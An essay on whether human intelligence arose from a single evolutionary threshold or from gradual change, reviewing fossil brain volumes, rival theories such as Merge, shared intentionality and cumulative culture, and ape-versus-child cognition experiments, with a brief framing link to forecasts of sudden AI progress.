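# Thresholds in the Evolution of Human Intelligence and What They Suggest about Machines

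## The question and the terms it needs

Humans, chimpanzees and bonobos descend from the same extinct population of apes, which biologists call their last common ancestor. Every species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees and bonobos is a hominin, including *Homo sapiens*, the Neanderthals and many older species known only from fossils. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dated the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. That is recent by evolutionary standards, since monkeys and apes as a group go back some 35 million years.

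The two lines are still alike in body and surprisingly alike in brain. Both brains have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and humans have no extra "engineering" part that would explain trips to the moon. This comparison comes from *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. But a human brain has about three times the volume of a chimpanzee's and three times the neurons, according to Laland and Seed (2021) in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*. It also has a larger share of neocortex (the folded outer layer) and takes longer to mature.

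Humans and chimpanzees have done very different things with these brains. Chimpanzees use about twenty types of tool. Humans number about eight billion, and *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) puts their total weight at 0.43 billion tonnes, roughly ten times that of all wild land vertebrates. The paper also multiplies the weight of each kind of animal by the distance it travels in a year. On that measure, humans move about 40 times as much as all wild land mammals, birds, insects and other arthropods together, and about six times as much by walking alone.

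So a modest-looking biological difference goes with an enormous practical one. The question is whether the practical difference came from one decisive step or from many changes, none of them decisive. A decisive step here means a single change that, with everything else already in place, would account for most of the later difference between humans and other apes. The question matters to AI forecasters because, if a small change to an ape brain was enough to yield science and industry, a small improvement to an AI system might have a similarly outsized effect. Steady progress beforehand would then give little warning.

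### A short timeline

Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, collected average brain volumes for hominin species, which researchers get by measuring the inside of fossil skulls. Beside approximate dates, the averages look like this:

| Years ago | Species or event | Average brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5–6.3 million | Human and chimpanzee lines split | Unknown (living chimpanzees: 405 ml) |
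| From 4.2 million | Australopithecines, small-brained hominins of Africa | About 370 to 508 ml, depending on the species |
| About 2.6 million | Earliest *Homo* | 609 ml in *Homo habilis* |
| About 2 million | *Homo erectus*, broadly defined | 825 ml in Kenya, 959 ml in Java and China |
| About 300,000 | *Homo sapiens* | 1,499 ml in ice-age skulls |
| About 12,000 | Farming | No separate figure |
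| About 250 | Industry | 1,330 ml in living people |

Some of these figures come from very few skulls. The average for *Homo habilis* is based on six, and the 370 ml at the bottom of the australopithecine range comes from one. The date of the split is also unsettled. The review *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes* cites estimates from 5 million to 10.6 million years ago. Many researchers count *Sahelanthropus*, a fossil from Chad about 7 million years old, as the earliest hominin. But if Yoo and colleagues have the date right, it lived before the human line split off and can't belong to it. Its brain, at 360 to 370 ml, was smaller than a chimpanzee's.

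The broad pattern holds despite these doubts. Hominin brains stayed close to ape size for more than half the time since the split. The brain of *Australopithecus afarensis*, at 446 ml, was only about a tenth larger than a living chimpanzee's. The large increase came later. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* cites a statistical model that dates the change of pace to about 2.1 million years ago, near the first appearance of *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the growth as one small step after another. Tattersall and colleagues find it "extremely episodic and irregular", and they think it happened separately in at least three lineages of *Homo*. The difference matters for the argument because a smooth average across several species can hide jumps within any one of them.

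The bottom of the table shows that people today have brains about 11% smaller than the ice-age average for their own species, and smaller than the Neanderthal average of 1,415 ml. Farming and industry arrived without any further growth in the brain, so whatever humans gained from brain size, they had gained well before farming began. A small brain also doesn't rule out skilled work. *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall hominin from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of about 430 ml and could still make sophisticated tools, according to the review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

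### Four things people call a threshold

In the strict sense, a threshold is a level of some quantity at which a small increase produces a disproportionately large effect. Writers on human origins use the word for at least four situations, which require different evidence.

Sometimes people mean only that the cause changed suddenly. An example would be a mutation that reorganised the brain and spread through a population within a few thousand years. This need not involve a threshold in the strict sense, since a large change in the cause produced a large change in the effect.

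In other cases, a gradual change in the cause still has a large effect. The entry on uniquely human cognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of recognising the pattern ABAB, which requires an animal to hold at least four items in memory. Going from two items to three doesn't help with this task, but going from three to four lets the animal recognise the whole pattern. An observer who tested only pattern recognition would conclude that something new had appeared in the brain, when memory had grown by just one item.

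A self-reproducing process is a special case, and probably the most important one. Yudkowsky and Soares use the nuclear chain reaction. Each neutron that splits a uranium atom releases further neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The multiplier is the average number of new units that each unit gives rise to, here neutrons per neutron. Adding uranium raises it smoothly, and nothing about the individual collisions changes when it goes from just below 1 to just above 1. The outcome changes completely. If the process starts with an amount S and the multiplier is m, then after n rounds the amount is S × mⁿ:

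| Multiplier | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% of the start | About 0.6% of the start |
| 1.00 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1.05 | 163% of the start | About 130 times the start |

The same arithmetic applies to anything that spreads by copying, including a skill that each person who has it teaches to m others. It also shows why the multiplier's rise past 1 may not look dramatic at the time. With a multiplier of 1.001, the amount takes almost 700 rounds to double. With a multiplier of 1.05, it grows about 130-fold in a hundred rounds, but that takes 2,500 years if each round is a human generation of 25 years. The growth would seem slow to people living through it, but almost instantaneous in a fossil record that spans six million years.

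In the last situation, several ingredients work only together. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that this may have been true of humans, with many factors each having to be good enough before the whole system worked. Laland and Seed argue for something similar. They find no single uniquely human trait that explains human performance by itself. In their account, the abilities strengthen one another. Language, for instance, lets a child combine ideas about objects and actions, and distinctively human tool use appears only after that. If ingredients do combine this way, the last one to arrive will look decisive even when it mattered no more than the rest.

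A sudden cause should appear as a jump in the cause itself, such as a change in a gene or in the shape of skulls. If a gradual cause had a large effect, the record should show the cause changing smoothly and the effect appearing abruptly. For a self-reproducing process, the relevant evidence is how often learners picked up a skill and how many of them passed it on. If the ingredients work only in combination, some of them should appear singly in other apes or earlier hominins, without the effect. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, since a new ingredient could push the multiplier of a self-reproducing process above 1.

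### What it would take to find a decisive step

People often claim that one thing "made us human". In *Expanding the causal menu*, Planer and Pain (2024) list recent candidates: cooperative breeding, the domestication of fire, pair-bonding, weapons, and shared intentionality, which is the capacity and motivation to form joint goals and joint attention with others. They suspect that people who propose these are trying to identify one difference that set hominins on a separate path, rather than explain all of human evolution.

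To make that idea precise, Planer and Pain use the example of someone starting a fire by striking a match under a pile of wood. The fire needed oxygen as much as it needed the match, but the oxygen was already there, and striking the match was the only change just before the wood caught. Planer and Pain call the oxygen a potential difference maker and the striking the actual difference maker. In their second example, someone lights a gas burner by turning a knob and striking a match. Here two things changed, so it makes no sense to ask which of them was *the* cause.

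A good deal of argument about human origins establishes only that something was oxygen. It may well be true that nobody could paint a cave without a large working memory (the capacity to hold and use information for a few seconds). This does not tell us that working memory changed shortly before people began to paint. Four things would make a stronger case:

1. A specified change. The claim has to name what changed in enough detail that a researcher could look for it and fail to find it. "Hominins got smarter" does not do this.
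2. A date. The change has to come after the split from the chimpanzee line and before the achievements it is meant to explain.
3. Evidence that the later achievements needed it, so that hominins without the change could not have got there by another route.
4. Evidence that it sufficed, given what was already there. Nobody has to show that it would have worked in a lizard, only that no further missing piece had to arrive afterwards.

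The last of these is the hardest to meet, and it is what makes the claim interesting. One fallback position is that a genetic change was necessary but not sufficient for modern behaviour. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, quoted by Planer and Pain, replies that attention would then shift to the additional factors. Long delays raise the same problem. If the decisive change came with *Homo sapiens* 300,000 years ago, the roughly 288,000 years before farming need explaining. Either another ingredient was missing, or a slow self-reproducing process was at work the whole time. The second explanation would allow the early change to remain the decisive step, but it needs separate evidence.

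Dates can also count against a candidate. Archaeologists long thought that art, ornaments and complex tools appeared together in Europe about 50,000 years ago, and many inferred that a mutation was responsible. *What made us “hunter-gatherers of words”* criticizes these accounts for never making very explicit how such objects were supposed to depend on a modern mind. Later discoveries, many of older objects from Africa, showed the same innovations appearing, vanishing and reappearing. Planer and Pain point out that an inherited mental ability should not come and go like that. Population density and the risk of running out of food, however, could fluctuate in this way.

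They also distinguish causes that work like a switch from causes that work like a dial. Striking a match lights a burner, for example, and turning the knob sets the height of the flame. A decisive step is usually a switch. If what needs explaining varies by degree, a switch can at most explain why it exists at all, not how much of it there is.

### Ability, knowledge and dominance

We also need to specify what the step is supposed to explain. "Human intelligence" can mean what one person can work out alone, or what a group knows, most of which no living member discovered. People also infer it from our species' power over its surroundings. Each of these may have its own history, and a jump in one is weak evidence of a jump in another.

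The gap is hardest to determine in individual ability. *Communication for collaborative computation* describes an emerging consensus that people often do worse than apes on cognitive tasks but are far better at learning from others and at inferring what others think and want. This probably understates individual human ability. Laland and Seed recount how a young chimpanzee beat university students on a spatial memory test, but students who later got the same amount of training did substantially better than the chimpanzee. They also note that no other species consistently outperforms humans across several kinds of task.

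Accumulated knowledge is distinct from the quality of a person's brain. The usual example is the European explorers who got lost and died because they lacked what local people knew, though their brains were no worse than anyone else's. That local knowledge was a product of cumulative culture, which is learned behaviour that people improve over generations until it exceeds what one individual could invent alone.

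Dominance is less closely tied to intelligence than people tend to assume. The online forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives the example of leopards, which kill chimpanzees even though chimpanzees are presumably cleverer. A comment on the post quotes the writer David Chapman, who holds that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that strongly empowering technologies began to build up only a few thousand years ago. This understates the power of early humans. Rosenberg and colleagues refer to human-driven extinctions of large mammals that began around 50,000 years ago, long before farming, and no chimpanzee population has caused comparable extinctions.

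But the steepest part of the rise is very recent. There were about 600 million people in 1700 and more than 8 billion in 2023, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*, and Rosenberg and colleagues find that human movement has grown about 40-fold since 1850. Much of this growth came from engines and fossil fuels, and almost certainly none of it came from a change in inherited ability. AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's), suggests that human evolution may have brought a sudden jump in the returns to intelligence without one in intelligence itself. Humans may also owe their success more to groups that share innovations than to clever individuals. Laland and Seed think that humans would have appeared less cognitively distinct 50,000 years ago than they do today,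 even though their brains were, if anything, larger then.

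## Proposed decisive steps and theories of gradual change

Many researchers look for a single decisive step partly because they think evolution had too little time for several. According to *(No) Empathy for the Monkey?*, a critical review by de Saint-Laurent (2015), the psychologist Michael Tomasello argued in a 1999 book that two million years gave evolution time for only one main difference. *The Triadic Roots of Human Cognition* (Cook, 2018) likewise allows for only one major "rewiring" of the brain.

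The short time available is weak evidence for a single step. Two million years is about 80,000 human generations, and de Saint-Laurent points out that a small genetic difference can reshape a whole animal if it affects the genes that organise development. Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues (2014), who support a sudden change, cite the beaks of Galápagos finches and the human ability to digest milk as examples of fast evolution in *How Could Language Have Evolved?* But if evolution can work that fast, there was also time for dozens of changes. A single-step theory needs a better argument, and the usual one is that one new ability would have brought the others with it.

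### Merge

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick think the new ability was Merge, an operation that joins two elements of language into a unit and can then join that unit to something else. In a paper with Bolhuis and other colleagues, they give the example of *the* and *apples*, which Merge joins into the set {the, apples}. Merging that set with *ate* gives {ate, {the, apples}}. Merge can be repeated without limit, so a finite vocabulary yields an unlimited number of phrases within phrases.

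Merge also accounts for words in human languages that appear in one position but are understood in another, so the theory needs no separate rule for moving words. In "Guess what boys eat", *what* comes before *boys*, but we understand it as the thing eaten. Merge first builds {boys, {eat, what}}, then joins that set to the *what* already inside it to give {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}. Speakers normally pronounce only the first *what*.

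Chomsky thinks Merge first worked on concepts inside the head and speech came later as a way to express the results, so language did not begin as communication. Merge would help produce the rest of human thought because someone who can combine concepts without limit can also plan, and can reason about things that don't exist. Chomsky (2005), in *Three Factors in Language Design*, lists mathematics, creative imagination and intricate social practices among the distinctively human capacities, and reports a common assumption that language is essential to them.

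*Wandering tales* (Corballis, 2013) quotes Chomsky's account, in which the brain was rewired in one individual, whom he calls Prometheus, in a small group from which everyone alive descends. In *The Siege of Paris*, an essay in the magazine Inference, Berwick and Chomsky try to show how slight such a rewiring could be. They start with a circuit that stores a sequence by passing each item along a row of slots. Extra wires and logic gates let the items also move back, so the last one in is the first one out. With this arrangement, called a push-down stack, a machine can put one phrase on hold, process another inside it, and return to the first. Berwick and Chomsky call the example "entirely notional" and don't know whether brains contain such circuits, so it shows only that a slight change could have had a large effect.

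They also argue that Merge cannot exist in part, since a brain either can join two things into a set or can't. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, reply that the simplicity of an operation doesn't tell us how many evolutionary steps led to it. They suggest that hominins could first join only separate items, and later learned to rejoin an item from inside a phrase. Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, answer that each of these abilities is more complicated than plain Merge, because each adds a restriction to it. The proposal therefore adds steps without removing the final one. But Berwick and Chomsky accept that a simple operation doesn't imply a simple evolutionary history, and they agree that many steps came before Merge. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* describes a lone mutation as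 only the strongest version of the hypothesis. Estimating its probability requires mathematical models.

The proposed date has moved back considerably. In 2005 Chomsky put the appearance of the human capacities at "perhaps a little over 50,000 years ago". Berwick and Chomsky's 2016 book put it at about 80,000 years ago, according to *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* (2019). In their Inference essay they moved it back to between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago, because the ancestors of the San people of southern Africa separated from other populations between 200,000 and 125,000 years ago. The San have the same capacity for language as everyone else, so it presumably existed before the separation.

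This revision makes the theory more plausible genetically, but it weakens the case for a sudden change, which rested largely on language and symbolic objects seeming to arrive together. The oldest undisputed symbolic objects that Bolhuis and colleagues mention are pierced shell beads about 100,000 years old, so the new date puts Merge at least 100,000 years before them. Either people used Merge all that time without leaving a trace, or something else was missing.

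The number of ingredients is also a problem. Bolhuis and colleagues write that hominins before language lacked three things: Merge, a way to externalise its results, and the word-like concepts for it to combine. This is more like Planer and Pain's gas burner than their match. Chomsky admitted in 2005 that linguists could offer little more than descriptive remarks on how these basic concepts refer to the world.

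If the theory is right, an ape could learn many signs but would never build phrases within phrases. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, object that people also reach a limit quickly. Few can follow "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which has only two levels of embedding. Chomsky's supporters normally answer that memory limits how we use grammar, not the grammar itself. The reply is fair, but it makes the prediction about apes harder to test, because limited memory could also explain an ape's failure.

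### Shared intentionality

Tomasello (2022), in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, attributes the difference between humans and apes to how individuals interact rather than to how each one thinks alone. He accepts that apes know what others are looking at and trying to do, but argues that they lack shared intentionality. Two individuals watching the same bird, for example, are attending jointly only if each knows that the other is watching and that the other knows the same about them.

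His account begins when early humans had to forage together or starve. Individuals who shared badly or let their partners down found fewer partners, which favoured people who could form a joint goal and stick to it. Keeping track of a partner's view of the same object then gave them the idea of a perspective. This let them understand a belief as one person's perspective on an objective situation, and fairness as a balance between different people's interests. Pointing and miming helped partners coordinate, and conventional language grew out of them. The same skills made teaching possible, and with it cumulative culture.

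*The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2017) describes two stages in the evolution of human cooperation. Collaboration between partners probably began around 2 million years ago and was well established by 400,000 years ago. From about 150,000 years ago, whole groups began to share norms, institutions and linguistic conventions. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* (Sauciuc and Persson, 2023) reviews evidence against the theory and gives the theory's date for the change as 400,000 years ago, the end of the first stage.

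One difficulty with the foraging account is that children begin to share attention at around nine months, many years before they could forage. The anthropologists Sarah Hrdy and Kristen Hawkes have a different explanation. Human mothers, unlike other ape mothers, leave their infants with other adults for part of the time, so infants who were good at engaging several carers did better. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera now combine the two accounts, proposing that skills that helped infants win care persisted into adulthood, while skills that helped adults forage gradually appeared earlier in childhood.

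The combined theory is probably better than either of its parts, but it hardly describes a single step anymore, because it involves a change in diet, a change in child-rearing and a later change in group life, spread over almost two million years. The claim about apes is still precise, though. They should cooperate when they benefit from it, but they should not point at things merely to share an interest in them, or feel bound to a partner once they have their own reward.

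### Relations, sequences and imagined scenes

Other theorists look for a more general mental operation that could underlie both language and cooperation. In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli proposed that only humans reason about relations between relations. Cantlon and Piantadosi illustrate the idea with a dog and a doghouse, which go together in the same way as a bird and a birdhouse. A dog doesn't look like a bird, so recognising the match requires comparing the two relations.

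Penn and his co-authors thought that animals learn a great deal about relations they can perceive, but don't reinterpret them in terms of hidden causes or abstract roles. For example, weight explains both why a branch bends and why a falling stone hurts, although the two events look nothing alike. Someone who can represent this common cause can use it in a new situation. The same ability would allow a person to see that two very different actions both come from jealousy, or that *dog* plays the same role in many different sentences. This ability evolved after the split from chimpanzees, but the theory doesn't depend on a more exact date. The theory implies that apes will fail at tasks that can't be solved from perceptible relations alone.

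Magnus Enquist, Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind start with a simpler ability, memory for the order of events. They think other animals remember a sequence mainly as a set of fading traces, one for each event. The freshest trace is usually the latest event, so the animal can tell something about the order, but it easily confuses similar sequences. Humans store the order itself. We can therefore copy a long series of actions, understand that "the dog bit the man" differs from "the man bit the dog", and combine remembered steps into a plan.

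Despite its usefulness, this kind of memory is rare because the number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length, and most are useless to remember. Ten distinguishable events can form 1,000 different sequences of three and a million sequences of six. An animal that tried to learn about all of them would learn slowly. Human children have years of protection and guidance in which to find out which sequences matter. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an analysis of 108 experiments on 14 species, in which humans needed far fewer trials than other animals to learn sequences. Enquist and his colleagues see this as a difference in kind, while Cantlon and Piantadosi see it as a difference in degree. We can't tell from the number of trials alone which view is right, since a weak version of an ability and a clumsy substitute for it may both look like slow learning.

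Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis proposed that only humans can travel mentally in time, which means reliving past events and assembling possible future ones from the same memories. A person who can imagine being thirsty tomorrow will carry water today. People who can imagine several futures can compare them and practise for the one they want. Corballis thought language evolved so that we could share such scenes, because most of what we talk about is somewhere else or at some other time. Suddendorf's proposal in his 2013 book *The Gap* combined the ability to nest one imagined scenario inside another with the drive to exchange these scenarios with other people.

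Corballis later gave up the claim that the basic ability is uniquely human, mostly because of research on rats. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in a particular place, and they can fire in sequence again while it rests. In one experiment, rats explored 36 locations in an open area and learned which one held a reward. Before a rat set off, its cells fired in an order that traced the route it was about to take, even if it had never taken that route before. Corballis reads this as a simple kind of mental travel, which later became richer as hominins added people, actions and emotions to the scenes. He also favours a gradual origin for language. He cites a proposal that foresight became especially valuable between 2.6 and 1.6 million years ago, when hominins carried stone over long distances and made tools well before using them.

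The rat evidence weakens the claim that no other animal has anything like mental time travel. It is weaker evidence against the claim that something important changed in humans, because representing a route through a box is much simpler than planning for next winter. It's also hard to know whether the rat experiences anything like an imagined journey or whether its brain is just retrieving a map.

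### Cumulative culture

In the theories described so far, a better mind comes first and culture follows. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich give culture a much larger part in making the mind. Many animals have traditions, but each new learner largely rediscovers the behaviour, so the tradition is limited to what one animal could work out alone. If learners copy accurately enough, they can keep someone else's improvement and add another. After many generations, the group has bows, boats and ways to remove poison from plants.

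Boyd and Richerson asked in 1996 why accurate copying is so rare when it's so useful. Their answer was that the first good copiers in a population gain very little from it. Accurate copying requires a brain that uses a lot of energy, and if nobody around you knows anything complicated, you could learn the same things by yourself. It therefore has to spread at first because of some other benefit, such as a use for the same mental abilities in social life.

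Once this threshold is crossed, cultural evolution reinforces itself. When there is useful knowledge to learn, natural selection favours people who are good at learning it, and better learners build up more knowledge. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich argues that culture also changed the body. For example, cooking did part of the work of digestion, so humans could manage with smaller teeth and shorter guts. He compares the start of this process to crossing the Rubicon and thinks hominins probably crossed it around 2 million years ago, with early *Homo*.

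This theory fits best with the arithmetic of multipliers. A small rise in transmission fidelity, the probability that a learner copies a behaviour correctly, could make a skill spread when it would otherwise die out, and the equations of cultural growth make this precise. The theory also explains the long wait before farming more easily than a change inside one brain does. It predicts that apes have traditions, but none that build up beyond what a single ape could invent. But it does not by itself explain why our ancestors became better at copying.

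### More capacity instead of a new faculty

Cantlon and Piantadosi call most of these proposals "silver bullets". They complain that researchers tend to nominate whatever they happen to study, and that a special ability for grammar wouldn't explain tools or mathematics. They think a long list of special abilities is no better, because a theorist can add another item whenever a new difference turns up. The objection about narrowness is weaker against Merge and relational reasoning, which are supposed to apply to nearly everything people think about.

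They instead propose a general rise in information capacity, which is how much information the brain can store and pass between systems such as memory and attention in a given time. They attribute this rise to genetic changes that increased the density of neurons in the cortex, without requiring a new kind of circuit. They expect that other species will have some success at every task thought to be unique to humans, that species will differ on very basic tests of learning and memory, and that a small increase in capacity can produce an ability that looks entirely new.

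Cantlon and Piantadosi support the last point with a computer model that looks for patterns. Suppose a learner sees the sequence abbabbabb. It can memorise all nine letters or store the rule "repeat abb three times". The rule is only useful if it's shorter than the sequence, and they found that very short sequences generally have no shorter rule, so even a perfect learner would have to memorise them. Shorter rules became available only once the model could hold more than four or five items in memory. A learner below that level would find little structure in the world, however clever it was otherwise.

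The exact number depends on which operations the model starts with and how much space each one takes, so we shouldn't rely on it too much. But the general result, like the ABAB pattern, makes this theory of gradual change a theory of a threshold too. Other theorists arrive at similar numbers. For Penn and his co-authors, a relation between relations requires four things, and Cook thinks everything changed when the brain could handle the relationships among three. They could all be describing the same increase in memory.

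Memory capacity could also explain culture. Someone learning by watching has to keep up with the teacher's pace, so learning from others may demand more memory than learning alone. Language in turn reduces this demand, because a word like *aunt* packs several relations into one item.

The theory is too easy to confirm. Its supporters can take apes' partial success at a task as evidence of continuity and attribute failure to a lack of capacity. A better test would hold capacity constant. If apes consistently failed a task that requires almost no memory, or if two species with equal scores on basic memory and learning differed greatly in grammar or cooperation, capacity alone would not explain the difference. Neanderthal brains were close to ours in size. If their neurons were also as dense as ours, the theory implies that Neanderthals could think much as we do.

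### Two transitions, or many ingredients

The psychologist Merlin Donald argued in 1991 that there were several transitions. Gabora and Smith (2018), in *Two Cognitive Transitions Underlying the Capacity for Cultural Evolution*, describe and extend the first. Early hominins remembered events but could recall them only when something in their surroundings prompted it. Later hominins could prompt their own memories, which let them rehearse and refine skills and act out events for others. Donald called this the mimetic mind. In his scheme, spoken language and storytelling came next, followed by writing and other external records, a transition that needed no change in the brain.

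Gabora and Smith propose a mechanism for self-prompted recall, which they date to over 2 million years ago. With more neurons, a brain can store each event in finer detail, so two memories are more likely to share a detail, and one can then call up the other. A person who remembers a thorn as something sharp that tore flesh may think of it again while hunting and invent an arrowhead. In their view, more working memory alone wouldn't have been enough, because a hominin who could suddenly think of a thorn and the sun at once would only be confused unless it remembered enough about each to connect them.

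Gabora and Smith place their second transition after 200,000 years ago, with signs of it in Africa by about 100,000 years ago. People gained the ability to switch between focused thinking, which is good for logic and refinement, and a looser kind that brings unlikely ideas together. Gabora and Smith tested the sequence with a simulated society whose members invented actions and imitated their neighbours' best ones. Self-prompted recall improved the actions, and switching improved them further, but only if recall was already in place. Switching helped most just after the task changed. These results show that the order makes sense, but not that history followed it, because the simulation contained only the two abilities they had chosen. Their comparison with Chomsky is also shaky, because they describe Merge as linking items that are very similar or occur together, whereas Bolhuis and colleagues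 define it for any two elements of syntax.

In *What enables human language?* (*Science*, 2025), Inbal Arnon and colleagues move further away from the idea of a single step. They treat language as the product of several capacities with separate evolutionary histories, and discuss three aspects in detail. The first is the ability to learn new sounds, which songbirds share with us but other apes are poor at. The second is grammatical structure, which can become more regular as one generation of learners passes a language to the next. The third is the social side of language, including the urge to share information. Biology prepared people for language, but cultural transmission explains some of what Chomsky attributes to the brain.

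If language depends on several components that appeared at different times, it may have no single date of origin, much as the car depends on wheels, engines and roads that were developed at different times. The last component to appear could still have had a sudden effect, even if it wasn't the most unusual one.

### Which theories conflict

Much of this could be true at once. A larger capacity would have improved memory for order, which would have let people copy longer sequences of actions. Joint attention would have made teaching easier. Better copying and teaching would have made cultural transmission more accurate, until culture began to accumulate. In that case Cantlon and Piantadosi, Enquist, Tomasello and Henrich would each have described a different part of one process. Merge could have come much later and added grammar to a species that already had a good deal of culture.

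The theories conflict when their proponents claim that one change was enough, since at most one of these changes can be the decisive step. Tomasello would expect a very clever ape with no urge to share its thoughts to remain an ape in most respects, and the capacity theorists would disagree. Capacity theorists and supporters of Merge would also give opposite answers about whether an ape with a much larger memory could learn grammar. Researchers disagree about what language was for, too. Lieberman (2015), in *Language Did Not Spring Forth 100,000 Years Ago*, argues that it evolved over millions of years, primarily for communication, which is hard to reconcile with the view that Merge first served private thought.

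| Theory | Proposed change | Date | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | An operation that builds phrases within phrases | 300,000 to 200,000 years ago; earlier versions said about 80,000 or a little over 50,000 | An ape that freely builds new phrases within phrases |
| Shared intentionality | Joint goals and joint attention | 2 million to 400,000 years ago, then group norms from about 150,000 | Apes that point just to share interest, or protest when a partner breaks a commitment |
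| Relations between relations | Reasoning about abstract roles and hidden causes | After the split from chimpanzees | Untrained apes that match relations with no visible similarity |
| Memory for order | Storing the order of events itself | After the split from chimpanzees | Apes that learn arbitrary sequences about as quickly and accurately as people |
| Imagined scenarios | Assembling possible futures from memories | Perhaps 2.6 to 1.6 million years ago | Apes that prepare for several new situations in ways that habit can't explain |
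| Cumulative culture | Copying accurate enough to preserve improvements | About 2 million years ago | An ape tradition that has built up beyond what one ape could invent |
| Information capacity | More information stored and passed around the brain | Gradual, with no single date | Apes that always fail a human task with very low memory demands |
| Two transitions | Self-prompted recall, then switching between ways of thinking | Over 2 million years ago, then after 200,000 | Clear signs of rehearsed, steadily refined skills in australopithecines |
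| Several older capacities | A new combination of abilities with separate histories | Different for each ability | One genetic change that produced all the abilities together |

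## Experiments comparing apes with children

Most theories of a decisive step imply that apes will fail at something, and psychologists usually test this by giving apes and young children the same problem. Young children make a better comparison than adults because they have had much less schooling and experience with language, both of which change what people can do.

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, ran the broadest test of this kind. They gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and the orangutans in a care centre in Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year and were still several years from reading. The tasks were new to all the participants. Each participant completed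 all of them with the same human tester, which took three to five hours over several days.

Herrmann and colleagues compared apes with children to decide between two hypotheses. The first is that humans simply have more general intelligence, in which case children should beat apes by a similar margin at everything. The second, which they call the cultural intelligence hypothesis, is that humans have special skills for learning from their group. In that case, there should be an age at which children only match apes at handling objects but are already well ahead at dealing with people.

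The scores, as percentages of correct answers, were:

| Task (number of trials) | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Remembering where food is (3) | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Tracking food moved out of sight (9) | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Tracking food after a tray rotates (9) | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Tracking food after cups swap places (9) | 57 | 70 | 47 |
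| Choosing the larger amount (13) | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Choosing the larger amount after an addition (7) | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Finding food from a rattle (6) | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Finding food from the shape of its cover (6) | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Raking in food with a stick (1) | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Choosing a tool that works (15) | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| **All social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |
| Copying a demonstrated solution (3) | 86 | 10 | 7 |
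| Finding food from pointing and similar cues (9) | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Pointing out hidden food to a person (4) | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Gesturing to suit where a person is looking (4) | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| Following someone's gaze (9) | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Seeing what someone is trying to do (6) | 85 | 59 | 56 |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results strongly support the cultural intelligence hypothesis and give no support to the general intelligence hypothesis. But because the children did better than the apes at the three causal tasks that didn't involve handling a tool, the researchers also suggested that the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes of any kind, including other people's intentions. That would be closer to the theory of Penn and his co-authors than to that of Tomasello, who was one of the experimenters.

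The averages make the split between physical and social tasks look cleaner than it was. Each group of related tasks has equal weight, so the three copying trials make up a third of the social score. Without them, the children's social average drops to about 69% and the chimpanzees' rises to about 49%, which cuts the gap from 38 points to 20. On the physical tasks, the children would lead by about five points without the single trial with the stick. Guessing helps the weaker group more, and participants could succeed by guessing at nine of the ten physical tasks but only a third of the social ones. On the rattle task, which was physical, the children led the chimpanzees by 24 points, about as much as on the two social tasks that involved choosing between containers.

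Children were ahead at social tasks, but also at some physical ones. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020) cites a statistical reanalysis of the chimpanzees' and children's scores. If social and physical thinking were separate abilities, individuals who did well at one social task should tend to do well at the others. The reanalysis did not find separate social and physical abilities, though it found that the spatial tasks formed a group.

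### Ravens, monkeys and parrots

Pika and colleagues adapted the battery for ravens, which indicated their choices with their beaks, and tested eight birds at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months. The ravens did about as well as the chimpanzees and orangutans on most groups of tasks but clearly worse on the spatial ones, and they performed as well at four months as at sixteen.

The experiment began with only eight ravens, and one dropped out, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between ravens and apes. But Pika and colleagues report that long-tailed macaques and olive baboons also scored much like apes on the same battery. Either chimpanzees are not much cleverer than baboons, or the battery doesn't measure whatever makes chimpanzees cleverer. If it doesn't, equal scores on the physical tasks may not show that chimpanzees and toddlers have equal physical understanding.

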